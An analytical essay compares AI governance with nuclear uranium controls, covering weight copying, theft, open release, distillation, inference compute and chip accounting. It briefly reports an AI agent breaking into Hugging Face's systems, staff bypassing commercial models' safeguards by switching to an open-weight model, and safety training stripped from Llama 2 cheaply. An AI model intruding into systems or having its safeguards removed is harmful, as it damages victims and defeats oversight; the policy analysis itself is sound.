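A stock of enriched uranium is finite, so its weight and enrichment level limit how many bombs its owner can make. By the IAEA's measure, one bomb takes about 42 kg of uranium at 60%, so an owner with 42 kg has enough for only one. The size of a model sets no similar limit on its use, because a single model can do any number of jobs for any number of people, one after another or all at once. A cap in terabytes would therefore limit how large a model is but not how often people can use it.

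Because a stock of enriched uranium is in one place, a government that ships it abroad no longer has it. The Iran deal required Iran to sell any excess abroad or dilute it, and dilution works almost as well as shipping it away. If Iran mixed 42 kg of uranium at 60% with 800 kg of natural uranium, it would have 842 kg at 3.67%. Its 5,060 permitted centrifuges would then need five months to produce a bomb's worth, instead of ten days with the undiluted uranium.

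A government that sends a file of model weights abroad still has the file. The nearest equivalent of diluting enriched uranium would be further training that weakens a model's dangerous abilities, but this changes only the copy being trained, and anyone who kept the original can go back to it within minutes. Deletion also leaves any other copies intact, and an inspector who watches a technician shred a drive does not learn whether other drives hold the same weights.

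A bomb uses up its uranium, so a state with enough for only one bomb has to choose between testing it and keeping it. To replace the uranium, the state must enrich more, which gives inspectors another chance to notice. Running a model doesn't use up its weights, so someone who has them can try again with the same file after any number of failed attempts.

### Iran's unverified stockpile

These properties are very useful even when inspections fail. The IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites until the bombing of June 2025, according to Murphy's explainer, so its estimate of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% is probably accurate for that date. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month because of the danger. In a report of 1 September 2026, it said it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA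 Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). It also can't confirm whether Iran has stopped enriching uranium.

That is a serious failure of verification, but the amount of uranium still limits the danger. Wherever it is, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs. Iran could have spread it over a dozen tunnels, but the total would be the same. Producing enough for an eleventh bomb from natural uranium would take more than 5,000 SWU, or over a year's work for all the centrifuges that the 2015 deal allowed. Skilled designers might get more bombs out of the same stock, about 40 if each used 7 kg of weapons-grade uranium, the lowest figure in the Wisconsin Project's report. Other governments can plan for ten bombs or for 40, but they couldn't plan for an unlimited number.

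### One terabyte in 13 minutes

Suppose a developer loses track of one file, which holds a model with a trillion weights. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, the file takes up one terabyte, roughly the size Barnett gives for the best open-weight models. A link of 10 gigabits per second can carry those 8 × 10^12 bits in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

If everyone who has the weights file sends it to one new person every 13 minutes, there are 16 copies within an hour and more than a million within four and a half hours. Most people have much slower connections than this requires, but even a home connection of 100 megabits per second can send the file in 22 hours. The file also fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

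If inspectors found nine-tenths of Iran's missing uranium, they would reduce the threat from ten bombs to one. But finding 15 of 16 copies of a dangerous model would achieve almost nothing, because whoever held the last copy could replace the others in an afternoon.

Developers also make many copies before training is finished, since each group of chips in a large run holds a full set of weights. If one set of the trillion-weight model occupies 500 chips, a run on 10,000 chips contains 20 copies. Developers also save versions called checkpoints during training. Barnett argues that tamper-proof records of every file would not be enough to verify that weights had been deleted, because someone could reconstruct them from physical traces of the calculation, such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. He calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an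 unsolved problem" and concludes that a treaty should stop dangerous models from being trained at all.

A limit on AI models therefore has a different purpose from a limit on uranium. The stockpile cap in the Iran deal left room for a mistake, because a few extra kilograms of uranium shortened Iran's breakout time only slightly. But one extra dangerous model could be enough for everyone who wants it, because its weights can be copied.

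### Why leaked bomb designs did less damage

People can copy bomb designs as easily as model weights. Sastry and colleagues reject the parallel because a design is of little use without enriched uranium, whereas weights let their holder skip the expensive step of training.

The argument is strongest for harm that someone can do entirely with computers, such as breaking into networks or developing a still more dangerous model. It is weaker for biological weapons, because someone who learns from a model how to make a virus still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. The history of bomb designs is relevant here, since physical obstacles remain even after someone has the model. How much practical skill a good model can replace is uncertain. Governments could still restrict laboratory supplies, but this would not be a limit on AI.

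### Theft

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, data and engineering, so there is an obvious motive to steal its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Many of a model's safeguards are part of its weights, so someone who had a copy could remove those safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

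As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that weights are safe. If someone steals uranium, the next weighing should show that some is missing, but copying weights leaves the original in place, and an intelligence service that copied them would be unlikely to announce it.

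Unauthorised access to a running model is less serious than theft of its weights, because the company can close an intruder's account but can't delete a copy from the intruder's computer. Security Management reported, for example, that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was investigating claims that outsiders had gained access to Mythos, a model it offered only to a limited group.

Developers can at least slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A chatbot's answers are short text, so those machines need to send out very little data. At 10 megabits per second, copying out the terabyte of weights would take nine days instead of 13 minutes, which would give security staff time to notice. Thieves can respond by compressing the weights, and Barnett cites recent research on doing this aggressively.

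Good enough security would make weights more like uranium by keeping them in known places. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping them in the data centre where training took place and perhaps a few others, since otherwise inspectors would have to monitor every machine that might run the model. Other governments would need to check this arrangement, including whether an insider had made a copy. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. *AI Security Priorities* proposes hardware that enforces the protection, which might help. But a single lapse would be permanent because stolen weights can be copied, whereas the loss of a uranium cylinder is limited to the material inside it.

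### Open release

Many developers give their weights away. On 16 June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows almost any use. A month later, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that OpenAI later confirmed its own models were responsible.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, according to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware, which answered their requests.

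This was a legitimate use of an open-weight model, but an attacker could have done the same, and Z.ai could not have prevented it. If the company took the file off its website, anyone who already had a copy would be unaffected.

Open release also makes it hard to say whose stockpile a treaty should limit. The Iran deal capped one country's uranium, but a published model is in effect part of every country's stockpile. A cap on the weights a government may hold would have no effect if it could download them again the next day. Developers have commercial reasons to keep publishing, and researchers think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

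### Distillation

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without getting the weights, by training its own model on the answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, according to HEAL Security's *Anthropic Claude Under Large Scale Distillation Attacks By Chinese AI Labs*. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer could easily reach.

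The American government repeated the accusation in April, when a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns that relied on tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as Lawfare reported. In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's list. The agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Chinese embassy had already called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

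The training itself takes little compute. If an average exchange yields 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges yield 16 billion. Training a model with 300 billion weights on those tokens takes 6 × 300 billion × 16 billion, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could do in two hours. Training the same model from scratch on 17 trillion tokens would take a thousand times as much compute. The shorter training run is also below the 10^23 FLOP that the draft *International Agreement* would allow for further training of an existing model.

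Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, has no counterpart in enrichment. A company that sells a model's answers is also selling data that can train a competing model, whereas a nuclear power station's customers can't reconstruct the fuel from the electricity they buy. Distillation takes nothing away from the company, so an inspector couldn't detect it by checking whether anything was missing.

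It is much less clear how much ability the Chinese companies gained. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and from a government that wants to stay ahead of China. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who wrote the April memo, said only that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones, in the words of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Distillation works best on a model that is already fairly capable, so the copier has to either do the first stage of training itself or start from someone else's weights, which is not hard because many open-weight models are available.

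Companies can try to detect suspicious patterns, close accounts and warn one another, which is roughly what the agencies recommended. These ways of screening customers may slow distillation, but they don't limit what a rival can do with the answers it already has.

### Running copies takes chips

A good reply to all of this is that anyone holding the weights still needs chips to run the model, and governments can control chips much more easily than files.

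However many people have a copy of a model's weights, only those who own or rent enough chips can use it. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. In practice it needs about 16, because servers usually hold eight chips and the model also needs memory for the conversation in progress. At a tenth of their peak speed, 16 H100s would produce about 800 tokens per second, roughly as much text as 900 people typing nonstop at 40 words a minute.

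| H100s available | Copies that can run at once | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 62,500 | 50 million |

The table assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token. Many models of this size use only a fraction of their weights for each token and can run several times faster. The last row matches Koopmanschap and Barten's guess that about a million AI chips are unaccounted for worldwide. Even if all of those chips were in the wrong hands, they could run only a finite number of copies at once.

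Ord (2025) takes this reply further in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. If most future capability gains come from using more compute for each answer rather than for training, weights alone will be worth less, because anyone who runs them must pay for the extra inference. Someone who stole a model and ran it on the scale of today's leading services would spend far more on inference than the training had cost. The same chips could also run fewer copies. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, they can work on only a hundredth as many tasks.

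By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. To match a model that had 100 times as much training compute, a thief would need about 720 times as much inference per answer. With only 16 chips, an answer that normally takes a minute would then take 12 hours.

A 12-hour delay is crippling for a business with millions of customers, but it hardly matters to someone who needs a few very good answers. Ord notes that a firmer obstacle is that many methods stop improving the answers beyond some amount of inference, but he adds that developers are quickly finding ways past these plateaus.

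How well limits on chips can replace limits on weights therefore depends on the kind of harm. Flooding a country with personalised propaganda or running a large automated research laboratory requires many copies of a model running at once. A government that controlled most chips could prevent this even if the weights were public. But guiding one person through a biological attack takes only one copy running for a few days or weeks, so limiting chips makes no practical difference unless governments can control groups as small as 16 chips.

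Current plans mostly don't cover clusters that small. Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips but running it takes only a few, and expects that a dangerous model would very probably fit on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. The one-terabyte model just fits on 16 H100-equivalents, the largest group of chips that the *International Agreement* exempts. Inspectors also lack the tools to monitor inference, because the existing instruments for governing compute "were designed for training" (*Beyond Training*, 2026).

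As with centrifuges, a limit on inference chips restricts how much a model can do per day but not how much it can do in total. Sixteen H100s generating 800 tokens per second produce 25 billion tokens in a year, and another 25 billion the year after.

### Do old weights become harmless?

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stockpile keeps its value for as long as its owner can guard it. Weights lose value much faster, because better models keep appearing. Ord points out that stealing a model saves the thief the cost of training an equally good one, and that this cost has been falling about fourfold a year through better algorithms and cheaper chips. At that rate, if a model costs $100 million to train today, a rival could match it for about $6 million two years from now.

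This makes theft less attractive to a competitor. It also means that a government could delay the spread of a model by about a year or two at most by protecting the weights well, since others would soon be able to train their own.

A model can get cheaper without getting less dangerous. The hacking risk from a given model may fall over time, because software makers fix the flaws it can find and defenders may have newer models than attackers do. But a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2030, however capable the best models are by then. Vaccines and disease surveillance may improve by then, but much more slowly than software.

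Further post-training can also improve old weights. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June 2026 can train it in 2028 with that year's methods, on whatever chips are available by then.

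## Can dangerous use of chips be separated from ordinary civilian use?

Like chips, centrifuges have civilian and military uses, and an operator can switch from making reactor fuel to making bomb material within days. Governments can still tell the two purposes apart fairly well by checking how enriched the uranium is and how much fuel a country's reactors need.

### Two tests for an enrichment plant

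The enrichment level is the better test. A plant that produces uranium enriched to 60% is not making fuel for a power reactor, and a tiny sample is enough to show this. Some research and naval reactors run on uranium more highly enriched than power reactor fuel. Iran, for instance, said it enriched to 20% to fuel a research reactor in Tehran. But a government that gives this reason has to name the reactor, and a research reactor needs little fuel.

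The demand test compares a country's enrichment capacity with the fuel its reactors need. A one-gigawatt power reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, which takes about 86,000 SWU at 4.3 SWU per kilogram. Iran has one working power reactor, at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. The centrifuges allowed under the 2015 deal could have met about 5% of its needs. This test is weaker, because a government can say it is preparing for reactors it has not built yet, and a plant big enough to fuel one reactor is also big enough to make material for many bombs. It is still useful because reactors are large, few and easy to count.

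Bomb materials give off measurable signatures, and inspectors can find minute traces of them, whereas AI is general-purpose software. Afina and Lewis (2023), researchers at the think tank Chatham House, base much of their case on this contrast in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*.

### What the world's AI chips do

Within a single day, the same AI chip can answer customers' questions, simulate a protein, test a new training method and join a frontier training run. Switching between these jobs takes only different software. Ownership is also a poor guide to how a chip is used. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its rival Anthropic.

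By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Since chips take months to install, perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running. Epoch AI expected the total to double or triple during 2026, which would bring it to between 40 and 60 million.

The next table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) to show how much of this computing power the five best-equipped frontier developers used in December 2025. The last column assumes 40% utilisation.

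| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) | Share of a year's computing that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 0.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 0.5% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 1.3% |

Together that is about 6 million, or less than 40% of the 16 million. The estimates are loose, and DeepMind's could be from 1 to 2.5 million. So most of the world's AI chips probably do something other than frontier AI. They are used to select posts for Instagram feeds, run open-weight models, generate images and sound, and run workloads for cloud companies' many customers.

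A forbidden training run would be a very small part of all this activity, as the enrichment for one bomb is of the world total. The world's reactors, with a capacity of about 400 gigawatts, need some 34 million SWU a year on the assumptions above, and one bomb's worth is less than 0.02% of that. But anyone who diverts uranium from a fuel plant has to take it from a stock that inspectors weigh, or enrich it to a level that no power station ordered, whereas a developer who uses half a per cent of a year's computing on a forbidden run has the same chips afterwards and much the same electricity bill.

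The nearest thing to an enrichment level is the capability of the finished model, which a regulator can't determine by inspecting a chip. The regulator would also need to know a company's models in detail to estimate how many chips its civilian users require. OpenAI had around a billion users in 2025 and spent roughly half its computing on them, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents at the year's end. If each of those chips ran a model with a trillion weights at 50 tokens per second, together they could give every user about 3,800 tokens a day, which is a plausible amount. But if the model used only a tenth of its weights for each token, about 87,000 chips could do the same work, and the other 780,000 would be available for other uses. Civilian demand for AI also has no limit comparable to the number of reactors that need fuel, because people find new uses for AI as it gets cheaper.

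### What it costs to switch machines off

Governments would not need to separate dangerous from civilian use if they could accept idling the machines. Idling Iran's centrifuges would have cost little commercially. Assuming a rough price of $200 per SWU, Holdren's figure of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year before the strikes comes to $12–20 million a year. But Iran put up with years of sanctions rather than give up enrichment, so the market price is a poor measure of what the programme was worth to its government.

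Chips are far more expensive to idle than centrifuges. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If its capacity averaged about a million, each H100-equivalent cost about $15,000 a year. At that price, idling 1,000 H100-equivalents costs about as much as idling every centrifuge Iran had, and idling 16 million would cost about $240 billion a year.

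The owners are also still building. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on data centres and other capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) notes that this is nearly three times what they spent two years ago, and that investors are still waiting to see when it will pay off. Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

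An idle chip also loses value faster than an idle centrifuge, which is as useful as before when its owner restarts it. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so after a three-year pause, new chips could do the same work for less than half the price.

Iran's case somewhat understates how much civilian nuclear power depends on centrifuges, because Iran could buy fuel abroad. If every enrichment plant in the world stopped, most reactors would eventually run out of fuel. Enrichment agreements avoid this by allowing the trade in reactor fuel to continue. An AI treaty can similarly avoid much of the disruption to civilian use by forbidding only large training runs and letting chips run existing models, but this requires a way to tell training from inference.

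### Where training ends and inference begins

Nobody publishes a global figure for the share of AI computing that goes to training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, after research and development had the larger share in 2024. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report of one part training to four parts inference. Both figures could be right, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

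In simple cases, training and inference look different from outside, because only chips used for training keep exchanging updates to the model's weights. Software can currently tell them apart, according to Ansari, but the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as training and inference converge.

Reinforcement learning is the main reason, because the model's attempts at each task are inference. Suppose a developer has the model try each problem 16 times and trains it only on the best try. Writing a token takes two FLOP per weight and training on it takes six, so the developer uses 32 FLOP on inference for every 6 on training. About 84% of the computing in this training run is therefore inference. Ord mentions suggestions that OpenAI used many runs of an earlier model, o1, to help train o3.

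The attempts are ordinary text, so the developer can produce them in one data centre and train on them a month later in another. Answers written for paying customers can also serve as training material. A treaty could count all of this inference towards the limit on training, but then inspectors would have to find out what the developer did with the text afterwards. Inspectors don't have this problem with uranium, because enriching reactor fuel further raises it above 3.67%.

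Since extra inference can also make a model more capable without any training, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining the two kinds of compute in one measure, a weighted sum of their logarithms. With Ord's rule of thumb for how much training a given amount of inference is worth, the sum amounts to

effective compute = training compute × (inference per answer / usual inference per answer)^0.7

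A model trained with 10^25 FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference would then count as 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The paper calls its measure imperfect. Basing a legal limit on it would add another problem, because the model's count depends on how each user runs it and can change from one question to the next.

A rule that restricted training but permitted inference would still allow dangerous inference, even if the two could be told apart perfectly. Scher and Thiergart expect a large fraction of AI chips to run a few popular models, so an operator could show that its chips' activity matches an approved pattern. But they point out that chip activity looks very similar whether a model is answering questions about sports or about cybersecurity. Someone would have to read the questions to know which it was doing.

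### "AI chips are not like uranium"

The blogger thedavidsj bases an objection on this problem in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity. People use electricity for almost everything, but inspectors don't need to follow it past the power station, because it cannot be turned into a bomb. AI chips are general-purpose, so strict control of them would intrude on everyone who uses them.

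The blogger says they had a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls. They spent months looking for a technical way to block only the excessively risky uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. They accept some export controls and some rules requiring sellers to identify their customers. Their main fear is that the body running anything much stricter would hold enormous power and might never give it up.

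In an AI Frontiers commentary, Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is the bomb, whereas most uses of AI are likely to be commercial, or military but not weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions. They would rather leave AI to existing regulators of particular fields, such as drugs or aviation, and to new technical standards. This approach would suit a faulty medical device, but it would work less well for a general model that turns out to be good at designing viruses, because no regulator of a particular field would have reason to examine the model before release.

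A better answer to both is that a technology can be general-purpose while one step in making it is not. Millions of companies use electricity, but only a few enrich uranium. Likewise, a billion people use chatbots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and inspectors could watch those companies without monitoring users. Five companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so inspectors would have few companies to visit.

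This answer works only as long as training a dangerous AI takes a lot of compute. As the requirement falls, inspectors have to watch owners with fewer and fewer chips, and people who want a treaty disagree about where that leads. Some think that a laptop could in principle train a superintelligence. In their view, fairly light controls can slow AI down only while training methods remain wasteful, and after that only very invasive controls would work. Others reply that governments can keep the requirement from falling anywhere near that far. Governments could discourage research into training with less compute, much as they discourage research into cheaper bombs, and allow powerful chips to run only approved software, as iPhones and game consoles already do.

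The phone comparison is reasonable but incomplete. No law forces anyone to buy an iPhone, and people who dislike its restrictions can buy an ordinary computer. If ordinary processors stayed unrestricted, most people would probably notice little. Discouraging research looks harder, because a great many people want to improve AI, while few want to improve bomb designs in their spare time. Even in the nuclear field, scientists are free to publish basic laser research that could one day make enrichment cheaper.

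Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a scheme under which the United States and China would regulate AI together. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and either government could eventually halt the chips remotely. The post compares this to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which it says burden factories and pharmacies without creating a police state. It guesses that the chip industry would move from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. The medicine rules do reach individual customers, though, since pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can search. The post also concedes that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 would be a real loss of freedom.

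Nuclear controls spared ordinary users of electricity from inspections, but they required great effort from governments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says this effort included the IAEA, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It says the controls were somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck.

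### Exempting phones, laptops and gaming cards

The usual way to protect ordinary users is to regulate only specialised data-centre chips. Sastry and colleagues estimated that in 2022 these were less than 1% of all advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The first figure has probably risen. Companies bought roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, when the total tripled, but people buy more than a billion smartphones a year, so the share is still around 1%.

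The exemption would cover nearly every chip in the world, but it would help the economy much less than one might expect, because the remaining 1% includes the chips on which companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

Phones and laptops are safe to exempt for now. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, which nobody could do in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, the plan would tax them or have makers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, that point would come in the mid-2030s.

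But better algorithms could use up this margin much sooner than extra phones would. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, after three years 0.2–0.4% of today's devices could train a model as good as today's best. That is still millions of devices, and linking them would waste much of their computing power. Plan A would make the problem slightly worse because it requires companies to publish their training research.

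One reader of Astral Codex Ten would reject any restriction on what a person can run from a normal 120-volt outlet. A treaty could easily leave training at that scale unrestricted, because such an outlet can power about one H100 with its cooling, and one H100 would need almost 80 years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

Gaming cards are the difficult case because they still have much in common with AI chips. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a gaming card with a launch price of $999, is about as fast as an H100 at ordinary arithmetic. The H100, which costs around $40,000, is several times faster at the calculations used in AI and has 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with the RTX 5080's 16. Because of this overlap, American export rules restricted Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, in 2023, and the company made a slightly slower version for China.

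If a gaming card does an eighth of an H100's work in training, and slower connections halve that, about 5,000 cards could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, at a cost of about $5 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 500,000 cards. Exempting gaming cards is therefore fairly harmless under a high cap on training compute, but leaves a serious gap under a low one. A treaty could instead exempt only small numbers of cards in one place, which would spare someone with a single card but still cover a warehouse with 5,000. That rule fails if the cards are spread across thousands of homes, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concedes that very decentralised training on consumer electronics would undermine checks that focus on AI chips.

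Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. The one-terabyte model that needs 13 H100s to hold it would also fit in the memory of 63 such gaming cards, which would cost about $63,000, though it would run slowly. Changing a model can be cheaper still. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat for $200, using one graphics chip.

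Specialised models need little compute from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, therefore set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. On the assumptions above, 500 gaming cards could perform that many operations in 90 days. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on chips can't reliably reach models this small. They suggest using large data centres, which can be governed, to develop defences before such models become dangerous.

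## Can inspectors account for chips and computation as they account for uranium?

A treaty on large data centres works only if inspectors know how many chips each centre holds and what the chips have been used for. At nuclear plants, inspectors answer the equivalent questions with material accountancy, which means checking that the material measured on site matches the recorded stock, receipts and shipments.

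### Balancing the uranium books

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a running record of the material that comes in and goes out. At agreed intervals, staff measure everything on site and compare the result with the record. The difference is the material unaccounted for, and the US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation in symbols that amount to

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

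Suppose an enrichment plant that supplies one large reactor starts the year with uranium containing 300 kg of uranium-235. During the year it receives another 1,110 kg in natural uranium and ships out 700 kg in reactor fuel and 370 kg in tails. According to its records, 340 kg should be left. If the staff measure 336 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for.

This can happen without anyone taking uranium, because some of it sticks to the inside of pipes and every measurement is slightly off. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) tells plants that handle material in bulk to expect a result other than zero, which can even be negative. Inspectors treat the 4 kg as an estimate of how much someone could have diverted, then judge whether measurement errors are enough to explain it.

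Those errors matter more at larger plants. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, measurements of radiation from outside a container are accurate to within 1–10%, and laboratory analysis to within 0.1–1%. An error of 1% in the year's receipts would be about 11 kg of uranium-235 at the plant in the example. At a plant that supplies ten reactors, it would be 111 kg, more than the 75 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. Random errors partly cancel over hundreds of cylinders, but errors from a badly calibrated scale don't, because they are all in the same direction.

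Inspectors therefore check the operator's records against the material itself. They count the containers, weigh some of them, and hold radiation detectors against others. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of known energies, so inspectors can use a detector to estimate the enrichment without opening the container. For a more exact figure, they send small samples to the IAEA's laboratories. They also wipe cloths over surfaces to pick up stray particles. If a plant had declared only reactor fuel, its operator would have to explain even a few particles of uranium enriched to 60%.

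The agency leaves cameras and tamper-indicating seals in place between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors can rely on last year's measurement instead of repeating it. The agency also matches each recorded shipment with the receipt at the other end, so to escape detection, a false entry has to agree with the records of another plant, often in another country.

### Counting chips

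Chips are much easier to account for than uranium gas because they are separate objects that inspectors can count. At nuclear sites that hold only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and the Department of Energy treats any other result as a sign of a problem. If a data centre starts with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships 500, it should have 11,500. If inspectors find 11,480, then 20 are missing, and measurement error can't be the reason.

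Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry of AI chips. In Belfield's version, every advanced chip would get a unique identifier, and governments would record each change of owner and carry out random audits. Later generations of chips could have verification features built in. The IAEA already tracks fuel assemblies by serial number.

In the audit Baker describes, inspectors would choose serial numbers at random from the site's declared list, and the operator would have to show them those chips. If 1,000 chips are missing from a site that has declared 100,000, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of about 300 is enough for a site of any size if 1% of its chips are missing. To have the same chance of detecting a loss of only 100 chips from the 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 3,000. But 100 H100s would need ten months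 to reach even 10^24 FLOP, so failing to detect their loss could be tolerable under a treaty with a high cap.

An operator could claim that a missing chip had just left for another site, so Baker suggests requiring each site to hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them. Inspectors would also search declared buildings for extra chips and watch operators destroy old ones.

Chips are easier to fake than uranium. A container of lead won't give off the gamma rays of uranium-235, but a broken or counterfeit chip can carry a working chip's serial number. One remedy is to give each chip a secret digital key that it can use to prove its identity. The key would also let inspectors check a chip's location remotely. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that answer signals from servers at known places. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within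 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km from the server. But if someone extracts the key, another machine can answer in the chip's place. Physical visits avoid this problem and could start at once.

The number of visits also looks manageable. The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year around 2020, and Baker cites estimates that the world had 100 to 1,000 large data centres at about that time. Three visits a year to 1,000 sites would be about as many inspections as the IAEA already makes. The numbers of sites and chips have grown since then, but inspectors' work grows mainly with the number of sites, because the sample of 300 stays the same.

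The weak point of a chip account is the opening stock, the count of chips that exist when the account begins. Companies sold millions of chips before any registry existed, and inspectors can't tell that a chip is missing if it was never recorded. Nuclear accounts have the same weakness. When a country's agreement with the IAEA takes effect, the country must declare all its nuclear material, and the agency must then find out whether the declaration is complete. An account also fails without a closing stock, a count of what is there at the end, which is why the IAEA can't say how much enriched uranium Iran has now.

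### Few makers, many smugglers

Governments could keep track of newer chips by registering them at the factory, and there are few factories. According to Belfield, many steps in chipmaking have only one to three companies each, compared with 6 to 59 for each controlled nuclear good. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In 2020, Taiwan's TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Sastry and colleagues also put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at over 90%.

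Accounting for chips could begin earlier in production than it does for uranium. Under the IAEA's rules, full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Some countries also report the yearly output of their mines, but without detailed accounts. At a chip factory, inspectors could count every chip from the moment it was finished. Baker suggests sensors on the production machines, checks on purchases of materials, and inspectors at the exits. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar at each other's missile factories, where 30 monitors lived near the site and checked every outgoing load large enough to hold a banned missile.

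In their AI Frontiers commentary, Horowitz and Kahn reply that this concentration is temporary, since export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to catch up. It is also partial, because the skill to make slightly less advanced but still very useful chips is already spreading quickly.

The argument about time is strong against export controls, which stop working once the other side can make its own chips. It is weaker against a treaty that includes China, because inspectors could count chips in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. More factories would mean more work for inspectors, but the system would fail only if a country outside the treaty learned to make advanced chips or a member built a secret factory.

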